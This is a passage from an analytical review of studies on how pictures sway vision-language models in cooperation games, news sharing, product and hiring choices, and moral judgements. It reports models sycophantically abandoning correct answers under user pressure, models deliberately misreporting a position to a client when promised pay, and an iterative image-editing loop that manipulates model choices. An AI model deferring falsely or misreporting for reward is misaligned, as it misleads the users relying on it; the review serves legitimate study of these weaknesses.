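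|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 3 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 80 | 60 | 77 |
| Pixtral-12B | 74 | 126 | 147 |
| LLaMA-3.2 | 172 | 159 | 159 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 200 | 183 | 193 |

The sixth model, GPT-4o, defected only 0.63 times in 200 with kind pictures and 3.21 times with selfish ones. Every model except LLaMA-3.2 defected significantly more often with the selfish pictures, though the evidence for Gemini is weaker (p = 0.02).

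In Pixtral, this content effect is smaller than the change that came with attaching any picture. Pixtral defected in 37 per cent of rounds without a picture, 63 per cent with kind pictures and 73 per cent with selfish ones. Kindness is unlikely to encourage defection, so most of the rise is probably a presence effect. Ong did not include neutral pictures, but if the defection rate with them had fallen between the rates for kind and selfish pictures, the presence effect would be 26 to 36 percentage points, compared with the 10-point difference between kind and selfish.

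Having a picture at all does not affect every model the same way. Gemini and LLaMA-3.2 defected less often with either set of pictures than with none, although LLaMA's drop of 13 is only a little over twice its standard error. For Qwen, kind pictures may have encouraged cooperation while selfish ones had no effect, or any picture may have lowered defections by about 12, with kind content lowering them further and selfish content raising them again. Ong suggests that distraction may explain the changes that occurred with both sets, but does not investigate them.

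The effects also varied widely between pictures in the same set. For Pixtral, the standard deviation across the kind pictures was 25 defections. If every kind picture had the same effect, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 7. Subtracting the chance variance leaves a standard deviation of about 24 defections, or 12 percentage points, which is more than the average gap between kind and selfish pictures.

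The same check suggests that LLaMA-3.2, which Ong describes as robust, also responds to individual pictures, but not according to whether they show kindness. Its average was the same for both sets of pictures, but the standard deviation within each set was about 17, when chance would give about 6.

Ong compares averages per picture, but the pictures are less varied than their number suggests. GPT-4o's image generator often returned almost the same scene with the same characters and only swapped one object for another, such as money for burgers.

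### How large is the effect?

Ong reports the size of each difference as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by a typical standard deviation. The usual formula for two groups of similar size is

d = (M₂ − M₁) / √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2)

where M₁ and M₂ are the averages and s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations. For GPT-4o, the published figures give

d = (3.21 − 0.63) / √((1.10² + 3.75²) / 2) = 2.58 / 2.76 = 0.93

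The paper reports 1.31. The same calculation gives 1.16 for Claude (reported as 1.63), 1.37 for Qwen (1.97), 0.87 for Pixtral (1.24) and 0.53 for Gemini (0.75). All the reported values are too high by a factor of about 1.4, or √2, as would happen if the calculation halved the denominator after taking the square root instead of before. All the corrected values except Gemini's would still count as large by the usual threshold of 0.8.

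Even a correct d is a poor measure of how much behaviour changed. The standard deviations here measure variation between pictures, so d is high whenever the two sets overlap little, even if the gap between them is small. GPT-4o has a slightly higher d than Pixtral, but its defection rate rose by only 1.3 percentage points, while Pixtral's rose by 10.

Percentage points can also understate a change when a model almost never defects. With selfish pictures, GPT-4o went from about one defection in 300 answers to one in 60, a fivefold increase but only just over one percentage point. Ong had set GPT-4o's sampling temperature to 1.3, above the default of 1, because the model defected so rarely, and a higher temperature makes unlikely answers more common. A rough conversion to the default temperature gives only about one defection in 200 answers, even with selfish pictures.

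Other features of the game can matter much more than the pictures. Without a picture, Gemini 2.0 Flash defected every time in Ong's game, but it cooperated in 96 of 100 one-off prisoner's dilemmas in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), which used different wording and payoffs. Ong also notes that the pictures changed defection rates by only about 5 to 10 per cent, which may not matter for some uses.

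### Mood, or information about the opponent?

The selfish pictures are presumably less pleasant than the kind ones, so the difference could come from mood, as in Zheng's investment game. Testing sad pictures in which nobody behaves badly, such as mourners at a funeral, would help separate the effect of mood from the effect of seeing selfishness.

A model could also treat the picture as information about the other player. The prompt mentions this player but never explains the image, so the model might take a portrait of an aggressive man to show its opponent. Defecting would then be a reasonable precaution.

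Models do respond to what they are told about an opponent. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a text-only experiment, several models went from always defecting to always cooperating as their stated similarity to the other player rose from 0 to 100 per cent.

*Kiss up, Kick down* (Sun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found a similar response to pictures. The study gave GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku fantasy characters as avatars and had them play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Each extra point of aggressiveness in a model's own avatar, on a seven-point scale, raised the amount GPT-4o proposed to keep by $0.86 and the amount Claude proposed to keep by $1.66. GPT-4o's proposals also depended on the opponent's avatar. When its own avatar was the most aggressive, it proposed to keep about $69 against the mildest-looking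 opponents and $64 against the fiercest.

Those pictures were part of the task because the models had been told whom they showed, whereas Ong's models had to guess. Repeating Ong's experiment but telling the models that the picture shows a stranger with no part in the game would show how much of the effect depends on that guess.

### Red and green payoffs

In a separate test, Ong presented the payoff table as a picture. One version had a green cell for mutual cooperation and a red cell for mutual defection, and the other swapped these colours. Each model made 1,000 first moves with each version.

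| Model | Defections in 1,000, cooperation green | Defections in 1,000, defection green |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 82 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 17 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 380 | 964 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 408 | 463 |
| Pixtral-12B | 30 | 123 |
| LLaMA-3.2 | 582 | 600 |

In the colour experiment, Gemini's defection rate rose by 58 percentage points, a much larger change than any model showed between kind and selfish pictures. Claude and LLaMA showed no significant difference between colours, although Claude had responded to the pictures of people in the first experiment.

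The comparison is clean because the two tables differ only in colour, but it rests on a single pair of images. The colour may also be relevant, since people often mark recommended options in green and warnings in red, and a model might reasonably infer that whoever made the table did the same.

### Three attempts to remove the effect

The simplest remedy was to begin the question with "Ignoring the image". This narrowed the gap between selfish and kind pictures in all five models that had one, but the reduction was statistically significant only in GPT-4o, where the gap fell from 2.5 defections to 0.6. Qwen's went from 16.5 to 14.3 and Pixtral's from 19.0 to 15.4. (These gaps are averages over 30 pairs of pictures. They differ slightly from those in the first table of results, where the averages for selfish pictures seem to leave one picture out.)

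The instruction also did not remove Pixtral's presence effect. With kind pictures it defected 127 times, almost exactly as often as before, although a model that ignored the picture should have returned to about 74 defections. Qwen defected more often than before with both sets of pictures, so the instruction may have changed its choices, as an instruction did in Zhang and colleagues' tests of refusal.

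Asking the models to reason worked better. Ong tested this only on the three open models, with a prompt to think step by step, consider the other player's point of view and plan ahead.

| Model | Kind, one-letter answer | Selfish, one-letter answer | Kind, after reasoning | Selfish, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 60 | 77 | 115 | 119 |
| Pixtral-12B | 126 | 147 | 161 | 162 |
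| LLaMA-3.2 | 159 | 159 | 142 | 136 |

The gap nearly disappeared in Pixtral and became small and statistically uncertain in Qwen (p = 0.06). Differences within each set also shrank. Pixtral's standard deviations fell from 25 and 22 defections to 7 and 9, when chance alone would give nearly 6. Reasoning therefore seems to have made the choice of picture matter much less. This supports the idea from the investment game that an irrelevant picture has more influence when a model must answer in a single word.

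But both models also defected more. Averaged over the two sets, Qwen's defection rate rose from about 34 to 58 per cent and Pixtral's from 68 to 81 per cent. Li and Shirado found the same tendency without pictures. In a game where players decide whether to contribute to a shared pot, GPT-4o cooperated 96 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 33 per cent after 15 steps of reasoning. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 games, and the reasoning model o1 cooperated in 16. Adding reasoning to protect a model from irrelevant pictures may therefore make it more consistent but less cooperative.

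LLaMA-3.2, by contrast, defected less after reasoning. It also defected slightly more with kind pictures than with selfish ones, which Ong takes as a sign that reasoning can amplify a picture's influence. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). Ong did not test the reasoning prompt without a picture, so we don't know whether the mere presence of a picture still affected defection.

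Reasoning is less helpful when the model needs the picture to answer. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) added true but irrelevant details to 506 pictures that came with questions, many about mathematics or charts. Qwen2.5-VL lost 6.3 percentage points of accuracy, while five versions of it trained to reason lost between 8.1 and 12.8. The newer Qwen3-VL lost 1.2 points, and its reasoning version lost 4.0. The models often used the added details in their reasoning as evidence for a wrong answer. It may not be possible to detect this from the length of the reasoning, because Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* that visual distractors lowered accuracy without making the reasoning longer.

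The last remedy was to mask some of the visual tokens so that the model could not use them. Ong tested this only on Pixtral, using the coloured payoff tables, and removed the written explanation of the payoffs so that the model had to read them from the image. One method masked the tokens that received the least attention from the final position, and the other masked those that received the least attention from the instruction's words in the first layer. He did not try masking with the kind and selfish pictures, because an irrelevant picture could be masked entirely.

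Neither method removed the influence of colour while keeping the payoffs readable. The effect shrank steadily once more than 70 per cent of the tokens were removed, but stayed significant until 90 per cent had been removed. By 80 per cent, the model was already guessing when Ong asked it simple questions about the table.

The middle layers may be a better place than the first layer to look for the tokens that matter. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied how irrelevant images lower Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy and found that the words of the question take up information from those images through connections in the middle layers. After training that reduced this attention, accuracy with five distracting images rose by an average of 16 percentage points. Whether such training would also stop a picture from influencing cooperation is untested.

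### Newer models

All six of Ong's models date from 2024 or early 2025, and there seems to be no published replication on newer ones. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*. They tested six models, including Qwen3-VL and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on moral dilemmas, presenting each one as text, as a caption the model had written from an image, or as the image itself.

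With images, the models were more willing to put their own interests above loyalty to friends. Many were also less sensitive to how many lives an action would save. As the ratio of lives saved to lives lost rose from 1:10 to 10:1, the probability that the 90-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2 would act rose from 0.1 to 0.6 with text but stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 with images. Captions gave similar results to text in this test, so the extra detail in the scene does not explain the change. The larger Qwen3-VL model was more consistent across formats than the smaller one.

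These results make it plausible that images still affect social choices in newer models, but the images in this study contained the dilemma itself, including its written description. A model that struggles to reason from text inside an image could show the same pattern even if unrelated photographs had no effect on it.

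## Does a picture make a claim, a product or a person look better to a model?

The pictures in the investment and cooperation experiments were irrelevant to the decision, so the best response was to ignore them. In this section, the picture comes with the claim, product or person the model is judging, so it can change the model's choice without the model being biased. For example, an assistant comparing two hotels should look at the photographs, and if one room has mould on the ceiling, it should recommend the other hotel.

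To detect bias, an experimenter has to change only features that carry no information about quality or truth. Write q for the quality of a hotel room, z for what the photograph shows of the room itself, and s for the style of the photograph, such as its light and angle. The style carries no further information if

P(q | z, s) = P(q | z)

A model that prefers the same room in warmer light is biased if the lighting is unrelated to the room's quality. Outside the laboratory, the two may be related. If owners of good hotels are more likely to pay a photographer, a flattering picture is weak evidence of a good hotel. An experimenter who edits the light breaks this link, but the model has no information about the edit. Some preference for polished pictures could therefore be sensible, though less so now that any owner can polish a picture with cheap software.

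Changing one feature at a time is especially important with pictures of people. Hausladen and Knott (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, generated faces that varied independently in age, gender, race, expression, lighting and pose. They measured how closely CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, associated each face with various descriptions. Lighting affected these associations as much as age did, and expression affected them more. An experimenter who compared smiling photographs of one group with solemn photographs of another could easily mistake the effect of the smile for prejudice. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) describes how to avoid this with real photographs by using an image editor to change the apparent race or gender of a face while keeping its expression and approximate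 age.

### News with and without a picture

A news photograph is often poor evidence for the claim it accompanies. *Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models* (Plebe, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which one item is a claim that five Wisconsin cities took money from Mark Zuckerberg in a wave of "election bribery". The picture shows Zuckerberg testifying before Congress, which has no bearing on whether anyone took a bribe.

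The experiment used 500 items from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, half true and half false, each with its picture from the site. Four models read every item with and without its picture and rated how likely a social media user was to repost it, from 1 to 5. Plebe and colleagues counted 4 and 5 as a decision to share, and split the 3s evenly between sharing and not sharing. They collected ten answers for each combination of item, format and user description. In early trials the models often refused to engage with controversial items, and the researchers worded the final prompt to avoid these refusals, so the absolute sharing rates are weak evidence of what the models would do by default.

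Across all models, adding the picture raised sharing, in relative terms, by 14.5 per cent for false news and 5.3 per cent for true news. The table gives the actual percentages shared for politics, the largest topic.

| Model | False, text only | False, with picture | True, text only | True, with picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.0 | 43.0 | 64.3 | 67.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 35.0 | 37.7 | 64.4 | 66.3 |
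| LLaVA-1.6 | 47.2 | 50.8 | 62.2 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2-VL | 64.4 | 78.2 | 84.6 | 90.2 |

Plebe and colleagues estimate that adding a picture raised the models' sharing of false news by 2.5 percentage points more than their sharing of true news. For Claude there was no significant difference. The gap looks larger in relative terms, with increases of 14.5% for false news and 5.3% for true news, partly because the models shared less false news to begin with, so the same number of extra points is a larger proportional increase.

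Qwen also had little room to share more true news. In politics, the picture reduced the proportion of items it did not share by nearly the same amount for false news (39 per cent) as for true news (36 per cent). GPT-4o-mini is a better example of a picture increasing the sharing of false news more than true news, since it had plenty of room to share more of both.

The general increase is harder to dismiss. It was measured over 500 different pictures, so a few unusual ones can't be responsible. The mere presence of an image doesn't explain it either, at least in GPT-4o-mini, where adding a blank image to the text hardly changed sharing rates. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that a blank canvas can change what a model refuses.

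But the wording of the two prompts also differed. The text-only prompt asked for the arguments that supported the message, while the prompt with a picture asked for arguments and elements in the picture that supported it, if there were any. The second wording invites the model to find support in the picture. A blank image contains none, so the blank control can't rule out an effect of the wording.

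An example from GPT-4o-mini shows how a picture could make a claim look better. The model was given JD Vance's statement that Donald Trump did not lose the 2020 election, which PolitiFact rated false. It wrote that the picture "likely portrays" Vance as confident and that his gestures could suggest conviction, and it gave the item the highest sharing score. Park and Kim (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?*, found a similar weakness when they asked models whether images persuasively supported a message. The models often answered yes because a persuasive cue was present, even when people disagreed. Asking the models to reason step by step was not enough to correct this.

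The models also had to predict whether a user would share a post, which doesn't show whether they believed its claim. People do engage more with posts that contain pictures, so a model could accurately predict that a user would share an illustrated post and still regard its claim as false. To test belief, an experimenter would have to ask whether the claim is true, using the same question in both formats.

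Plebe and colleagues also varied the description of the user, with eight personality profiles, 16 demographic ones and a condition with no profile. Psychopathic and narcissistic profiles made all four models share more, and an anxious profile made all but LLaVA share less. The models shared more true news than false when the user was described as a Democrat, and the difference was smaller for Republicans. These results concern how much the models share overall, so they don't show that a persona makes a model easier to sway with a picture.

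The results by race provide a rough check of that. When Claude judged false news on behalf of a Black user, the picture raised sharing from 25.9 to 32.6 per cent, but for a White user sharing rose only from 38.9 to 39.8 per cent. GPT-4o-mini showed no such gap, with increases of 6.0 and 7.4 points. Claude's response to pictures was also inconsistent across topics, and it shared false items about health and law slightly less with the picture than without.

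### Editing a photograph until a model chooses it

*Visual Persuasion* (Cherep, M R and colleagues, 2026) looked for the changes to a photograph that most increase a model's chance of choosing what the photograph shows. It used 100 pictures for each of four tasks: buying a product, choosing a house, booking a hotel and hiring a candidate. The candidates were computer-generated people.

Their most effective method repeats four steps:

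1. An image editor makes two improved versions of the original photograph.
2. Gemini 3 Flash compares them in three differently worded roles, and sees each pair in both orders. A vote counts only if the same picture wins both times.
3. A language model reads the reasons for the votes and writes several new editing instructions for the losing version.
4. The editor carries them out, and the best of the new pictures takes the loser's place.

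The loop assumes that every picture x has some hidden appeal U(x) for the model, and that the probability of choosing picture a over picture b depends on the difference:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(U(a) − U(b))))

If the votes are evenly split, the two pictures have about the same appeal and the search stops. It took 17 rounds on average.

Nine models then chose between pictures of different objects, for example an edited photograph of one house and the original photograph of another. Each picture was an original, a version made with a single general instruction to make it more appealing, or the final version from the loop. If editing made no difference, each type would win about 50 per cent of its comparisons. The table shows the actual percentages for six of the models and for 64 people who made the same kind of choice.

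| Who chose | Original | One general edit | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9 | 58.8 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.6 | 56.8 | 67.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.4 | 53.6 | 67.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29.0 | 54.4 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.3 | 53.3 | 70.6 |
| GPT-4o | 24.6 | 56.5 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 22.4 | 57.1 | 73.4 |

Most of the gain came from the single edit, which anyone with an image generator could make in a minute. People responded about as strongly as GPT-5.2 did. Qwen and GPT-4o responded more strongly, but these results give little evidence that models are much easier to sway than people.

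A different comparison does separate them. Cherep and colleagues also tried a simpler method that refined the editing instructions without making pictures compete. When they compared the final pictures from all their methods, the models chose those from the simpler method only 13 to 31 per cent of the time, while people chose them 51 per cent of the time, almost as often as those from the competitive loop (52 per cent). So the competition between pictures seems to have found features that appeal to models and leave people indifferent. (Researchers have also optimised images to please a model directly, which is a separate matter.)

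### Was it only the presentation?

The different methods produced edits with similar themes. The edits gave houses a sunset sky and lit windows, and removed power lines and parked cars. Hotels got warm lighting, plants, marble tables and well-dressed guests. Candidates were shown smiling, in suits and in an office, and products were shown in furnished rooms with golden light instead of on white backgrounds.

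Some of these changes pass the test given earlier. The time of day when a photo is taken has no bearing on the house itself. But the loop also added swimming pools, fire pits and outdoor kitchens, and a buyer who prefers a house with a pool isn't biased. The prompts called for this kind of change by instructing the model that proposed the edits to avoid "small superficial adjustments" and consider "substantive changes", as long as the structure of the house or hotel stayed the same.

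To check that the edits had preserved each object's identity, Cherep and colleagues asked people to match the 400 originals with their final versions. Both raters got the match wrong for only 11 pairs, ten of which showed people. This shows that the objects were still recognisable, but an edit can add a pool to a house and still leave the house recognisable. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between presentation and substance can be fuzzy, and that some of the added amenities could rationally make an option more attractive.

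It is therefore unclear how much of the effect is bias. A follow-up test gave the editor a list of the successful themes and asked it to apply them to a photograph in a single edit. For houses, hotels and people, this worked about as well as the loop. But the list for houses still combined twilight with pools and patios. Repeating the evaluation with edits to only the light, then only the background, then only the crop would give a much better estimate. The hiring task is probably the closest to a pure test of presentation, since a photograph of someone in a suit is little evidence of how well they would do the job. People also responded most strongly in this task, choosing the originals 19 per cent of the time and the final versions 72 per cent.

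### Evening out the pictures

Cherep and colleagues tried to remove the effect by having an image editor make the irrelevant features of two pictures more alike before a model compared them. One pass reduced the effect a little and three passes reduced it more, but the models still preferred the optimised pictures. After the editing, their choices also depended more often on which picture came first.

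In the regression results, averaged over the four tasks, people chose the optimised picture over the original about 74 per cent of the time before the treatment and 55 per cent after three passes.

The treatment brings the two pictures closer together partly by removing embellishments from the optimised one, but also by adding some to the original, so a user could end up with a recommendation based on two inaccurate pictures. If one hotel really has better furniture, the editor might remove that difference too, because it has to separate relevant differences from irrelevant ones, and the line between them is as unclear for the editor as it is for the experimenters.

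### Attractive faces

Facial attractiveness is a clearer case, because it is irrelevant to most things a model might judge. The most direct recent evidence concerns reward models, which score pictures by how much people would like them. Developers use these scores to train and rank image generators.

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that several widely used reward models, including PickScore and HPSv3, gave more attractive faces higher scores. Researchers made particular facial attributes more prominent and checked whether the score rose. The caption was "a photo of a face", so no version matched it better than another. The bias persisted with other captions.

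The effect probably comes from the training data, in which people compare pictures and pick the one they prefer. ImageReward, whose annotators were least encouraged to follow their personal taste, was less affected. The researchers also note that the editing software may produce cleaner pictures when it adds some attributes than when it adds others, in which case part of the higher score would be for image quality.

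This result shows one way a preference for attractive faces can spread, because a generator trained on these scores would learn to draw attractive faces more often. It doesn't show that a chatbot would favour an attractive job applicant, since a reward model only outputs a score.

### From a student's portrait to a grey texture

*Edu-MMBias* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether feelings about a person carry over to something unrelated. It adapted the affect misattribution procedure from psychology, in which people see a picture that may stir some feeling and then judge a meaningless picture. If the first picture influences their judgement, they have presumably mistaken their feeling about it for a feeling about the second.

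Ten models received a generated portrait of a student, followed by an abstract grey texture that other models had already classified as emotionally neutral. The portraits varied in gender, race, social class, hobbies and health. The prompt described the portrait as context only and instructed the model to focus on the texture, classify it as pleasant or unpleasant, and give its confidence from 0 to 100.

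Li and colleagues combined each verdict and its confidence into a score s between 0 (certainly unpleasant) and 1 (certainly pleasant). Their index compares the average score after portraits of a reference group with the average after portraits of a target group:

index = ½ + ½ (average s for reference − average s for target)

Suppose the textures score 0.60 on average after portraits of healthy students and 0.70 after portraits of students in poor health (invented figures). The index is then 0.45. An index below 0.5 means the model rated the textures more favourably after seeing portraits of the target group.

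GPT-5.2 and some other models rated the textures positively almost regardless of the portrait. They also tended to rate a texture as more pleasant after a portrait of a student who was poor or in bad health. A simple carry-over of mood would have the opposite effect, since a picture of illness is presumably less pleasant than one of health. Li and colleagues call the higher ratings "inverted sympathy" and suspect that safety training has taught the models to respond warmly to vulnerable people. The older LLaVA-v1.6 showed almost no difference between groups.

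There was no condition without a portrait, so the generally positive ratings may have nothing to do with the students. A model that has to label a grey texture "pleasant" or "unpleasant" may just default to the politer word. The differences between groups are better evidence, because every condition included a portrait, but the portraits weren't matched in other respects. The image generator conveyed income and health through clothing, complexion and background, and any of these could have affected the rating.

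The ratings also did not predict how the models treated students. In another part of the study, the models received two portraits and a statement that both students were equally qualified, then recommended one student for an opportunity such as a scholarship. Most models favoured healthier students and those from poorer backgrounds. Across models and attributes, the correlation between bias in these recommendations and bias in the texture ratings was about zero. Marks and Vollberg's comparison of rated feelings with gambling choices gave a similar result.

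The recommendations were much more biased with portraits than with written descriptions of the students. Li and colleagues measured how far the recommendations departed from an even split, where 0.5 would mean that one group always won. For race, the figure rose from 0.009 with text to 0.187 with portraits, and for health from 0.045 to 0.128. They conclude that pictures bypass safeguards that developers built for text. However, the models could decline to choose, and the scoring counted every refusal as an even split. If a model refuses whenever a description mentions race but not when a photograph shows it, the model will look fair with text even if it is just as prejudiced. Reporting the refusals separately would show how much of the difference they explain.

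## Do pictures make a model agree with the user more, or hedge more?

Suppose a model correctly says the bus in a photograph is red, and the user replies, "I don't think that's right." If the model then calls the bus green, it has shown sycophancy, which means giving a less accurate answer to move closer to what the user appears to believe or want. It could instead hedge, for example by saying the colour is hard to make out or declining to name one.

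Most studies of sycophancy in vision-language models test whether a model changes any of its answers about a picture when a user disputes them. For example, *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) added seven kinds of social pressure, including appeals to authority and emotion, to questions about medical images, and counted how many correct answers changed. The question stayed the same, so the pressure caused the changes. But to learn whether the picture itself makes a model change its answers more often, an experimenter has to keep the user's words fixed and compare the proportion of changed answers between pictures, or between a picture and a description of it.

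### The same facts in a picture and in words

Pi, Miao and colleagues made the second comparison in *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (2025). They asked yes-or-no questions about the presence, number, position and colour of objects in a picture. The text version replaced the picture with a description that included the answer, such as "An image of a boy wearing a blue shirt". The user then either gave a tentative opinion, which could be right or wrong, or told the model its answer was not right and asked it to try again. The table shows the percentage of answers that differed from the one the model gave without a user opinion.

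| Model | Changed with picture | Changed with description |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 19.4 | 13.5 |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 15.6 | 5.0 |
| InternVL2-76B | 13.1 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 12.4 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8.7 | 2.1 |

Every model yielded to the user more often with pictures than with descriptions, but the pictures also made the questions harder. A description states the answer, while a model has to find it in a picture. Before the user expressed any opinion, InternVL2-76B scored 795 out of 800 with descriptions and 683 with pictures. A model that is unsure what it sees has good reason to listen to the user. The percentages also include cases where the user was right and the model corrected a mistake, and models made more mistakes with pictures.

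Pi and colleagues think low confidence is the main cause, and tested this by reducing the resolution of the pictures. At a sixteenth of the original resolution, the share of changed answers rose from 19.5 to 22.2 per cent in InternVL2-8B and from 18.6 to 22.3 per cent in LLaVA-Next. These increases are small, but the lower resolution also made the questions only slightly harder, since both models' scores without a user opinion fell by less than 4 per cent.

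Having a model describe the picture before answering does not reliably stop it from giving in to a user's wrong opinion. Pi and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B to describe the picture, consider whether the user's opinion was misleading and then answer. This reduced the share of its correct answers overturned by wrong opinions from 13 per cent to 3.5 per cent. When they only prompted the model to follow similar steps, without the training, the share rose to 35 per cent.

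### Disputed moral judgements

Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, tested 13 models on pictures of behaviour that people had labelled as morally wrong or not. They used 1,264 real-world images from the Moralise dataset and 600 synthetic ones from MM-MoralBench, all without captions. Each model first had to choose between "not morally wrong" and "morally wrong". It then received the picture again, with the conversation so far and a message that disagreed with its answer and pressed it to reconsider. The researchers counted any change of verdict as sycophantic, whether or not the new verdict was correct.

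| Model | Switched on Moralise (%) | Switched on MM-MoralBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 10.9 | 19.5 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 18.0 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 23.1 | 50.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 40.9 | 61.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 47.9 | 73.0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.6 | 60.8 |

Some of the high rates are not really agreement with the user. Qwen2-VL-2B first called 73 per cent of the 600 MM-MoralBench pictures acceptable and 27 per cent wrong. After the objection it called them all wrong, so it changed 73 per cent of its verdicts but never one that had started as "morally wrong". Rabby and colleagues acknowledge this problem for two of the models. InternVL3.5-38B did something similar on Moralise, where it abandoned about 82 per cent of its "not morally wrong" verdicts and only 10 per cent of its "morally wrong" ones. A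 model that simply deferred to the user would switch in both directions. These models seem instead to have needed less evidence to call a picture wrong after an objection.

GPT-4o responded to pressure mainly by hedging, which its low switching rate doesn't show. On Moralise, it gave no definite verdict on 22 per cent of pictures in the first round and 45 per cent in the second. The published switching rate of 2.5 per cent doesn't count these cases as switches but appears to include them in the total. Among pictures on which GPT-4o gave a definite verdict both times, it switched on at least 4.6 per cent.

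A changed answer also doesn't show whether the model has reinterpreted the picture or is only deferring to the user. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) examines the written reasoning of models under pressure to separate cases where a model adopts the user's suggested answer from cases where its description of the image changes.

### Why did everyday photographs give lower rates?

Rabby and colleagues also tested four of the models on 100 photographs of everyday scenes from COCO, a widely used image collection. Qwen2-VL-7B switched its answer on 6 per cent of the photographs, Qwen-VL-Max on 2 per cent, GPT-4o on 1 per cent and GPT-4o mini on none. They conclude that sycophancy depends strongly on whether a picture has moral content.

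The comparison with Moralise gives little evidence that moral content affects how often the two GPT models switch. GPT-4o switched once in 100 photographs, when its rate on Moralise would predict two or three switches. The difference is clear for the two Qwen models, but moral content is only one possible reason.

The type of question may also have differed. Rabby and colleagues do not state what they asked the models about the COCO photographs. If they asked a factual question, the comparison changed both the picture and the question, and a model may defer more on morality than on facts whatever the picture shows.

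If the moral question was the same, difficulty could explain the gap. A family eating pizza is easy to judge as doing nothing wrong. The moral pictures were much harder. Most models got fewer than half of the MM-MoralBench pictures right, although guessing would have given 50 per cent. Without captions, some of these pictures may not show enough to judge. Pi and colleagues' results also suggest that uncertain models give way more readily, so I think difficulty is a more likely explanation than moral content, though neither study settles the question.

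Comparing pictures within the moral datasets keeps the question fixed. Rabby and colleagues report that models tended to switch more on pictures labelled morally right than on those labelled wrong. In their figures, this holds for seven of the 13 models on Moralise but only five on MM-MoralBench, so there is no consistent pattern.

The user's wording had a much clearer effect. When Rabby and colleagues replaced the strong objection with a gentle suggestion, the rate fell from 23 to 1.5 per cent in Qwen2-VL-7B, from 41 per cent to zero in LLaVA-v1.6, and to zero in Qwen-VL-Max. The gentle version used only 130 pictures, but LLaVA's drop is far too large to be chance.

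A better test would use both kinds of question with both kinds of picture. The models would judge whether anyone in a COCO photograph is behaving badly, and count the people in a Moralise picture. The experimenter would compare only questions on which the model was equally confident before the user objected. If moral pictures still produced more switching on the counting questions, their content would be the likely cause.

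### Answers marked in the picture

A picture can also sway a model's answer when the user hasn't objected to it. In *Measuring Agreeableness Bias in Multimodal Models*, Lim and Lee (2024) showed models pictures of multiple-choice questions, first unmarked and then with one option already marked, for example by a filled-in bubble. The models' answers shifted toward the marked option, even on questions they had answered correctly without the mark. Gemini 1.5 Flash chose an option 30 to 45 percentage points more often when it was marked. Claude Haiku shifted much less in one layout, but in another it chose option C every time C was marked.

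Lim and Lee call this agreeableness, but a mark can also be evidence of the correct answer. A filled bubble might be the user's own answer or come from an answer key, and a model that can't tell which might reasonably give it some weight. A model might also reasonably treat the green and red colouring of the payoff tables in Ong's experiment as evidence.

Nobody seems to have repeated the test directly on newer models. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that models favour particular letters or positions when questions are hard, and that one model defaulted to "A" when uncertain. A repeat would have to control for this, because an experimenter who marked only option A could mistake the habit for an effect of the mark. Lim and Lee avoided this problem by marking each option in turn.

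### Paid to misreport

A model can also have an incentive to answer falsely that is unrelated to the user's beliefs. Hasani Balyani (2026), in *Read, Then Shade?*, cast small open models as advisers to a client who cannot see the scene, a line numbered from 0 to 20 with a red circle above one of the numbers. The model reports a number, and the client moves to that number. In the main condition, the prompt promises the model the highest simulated pay if the client ends up three units to one side of the circle.

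Each model saw 120 scenes in three formats: a picture, a sentence stating the circle's position, and both together. The rest of the prompt was the same in all three. The table shows how many reports had exactly the error the model was paid for.

| Model | Text | Picture and text | Picture only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 120 | 120 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 120 | 120 | 115 |
| InternVL3 2B | 120 | 120 | 28 |
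| Gemma 3 4B | 19 | 21 | 6 |

Three of the four models misreported significantly less reliably when they had only the picture. The middle column shows that adding the picture made almost no difference when the position was also written out, so the drop came from having to read the position from the picture.

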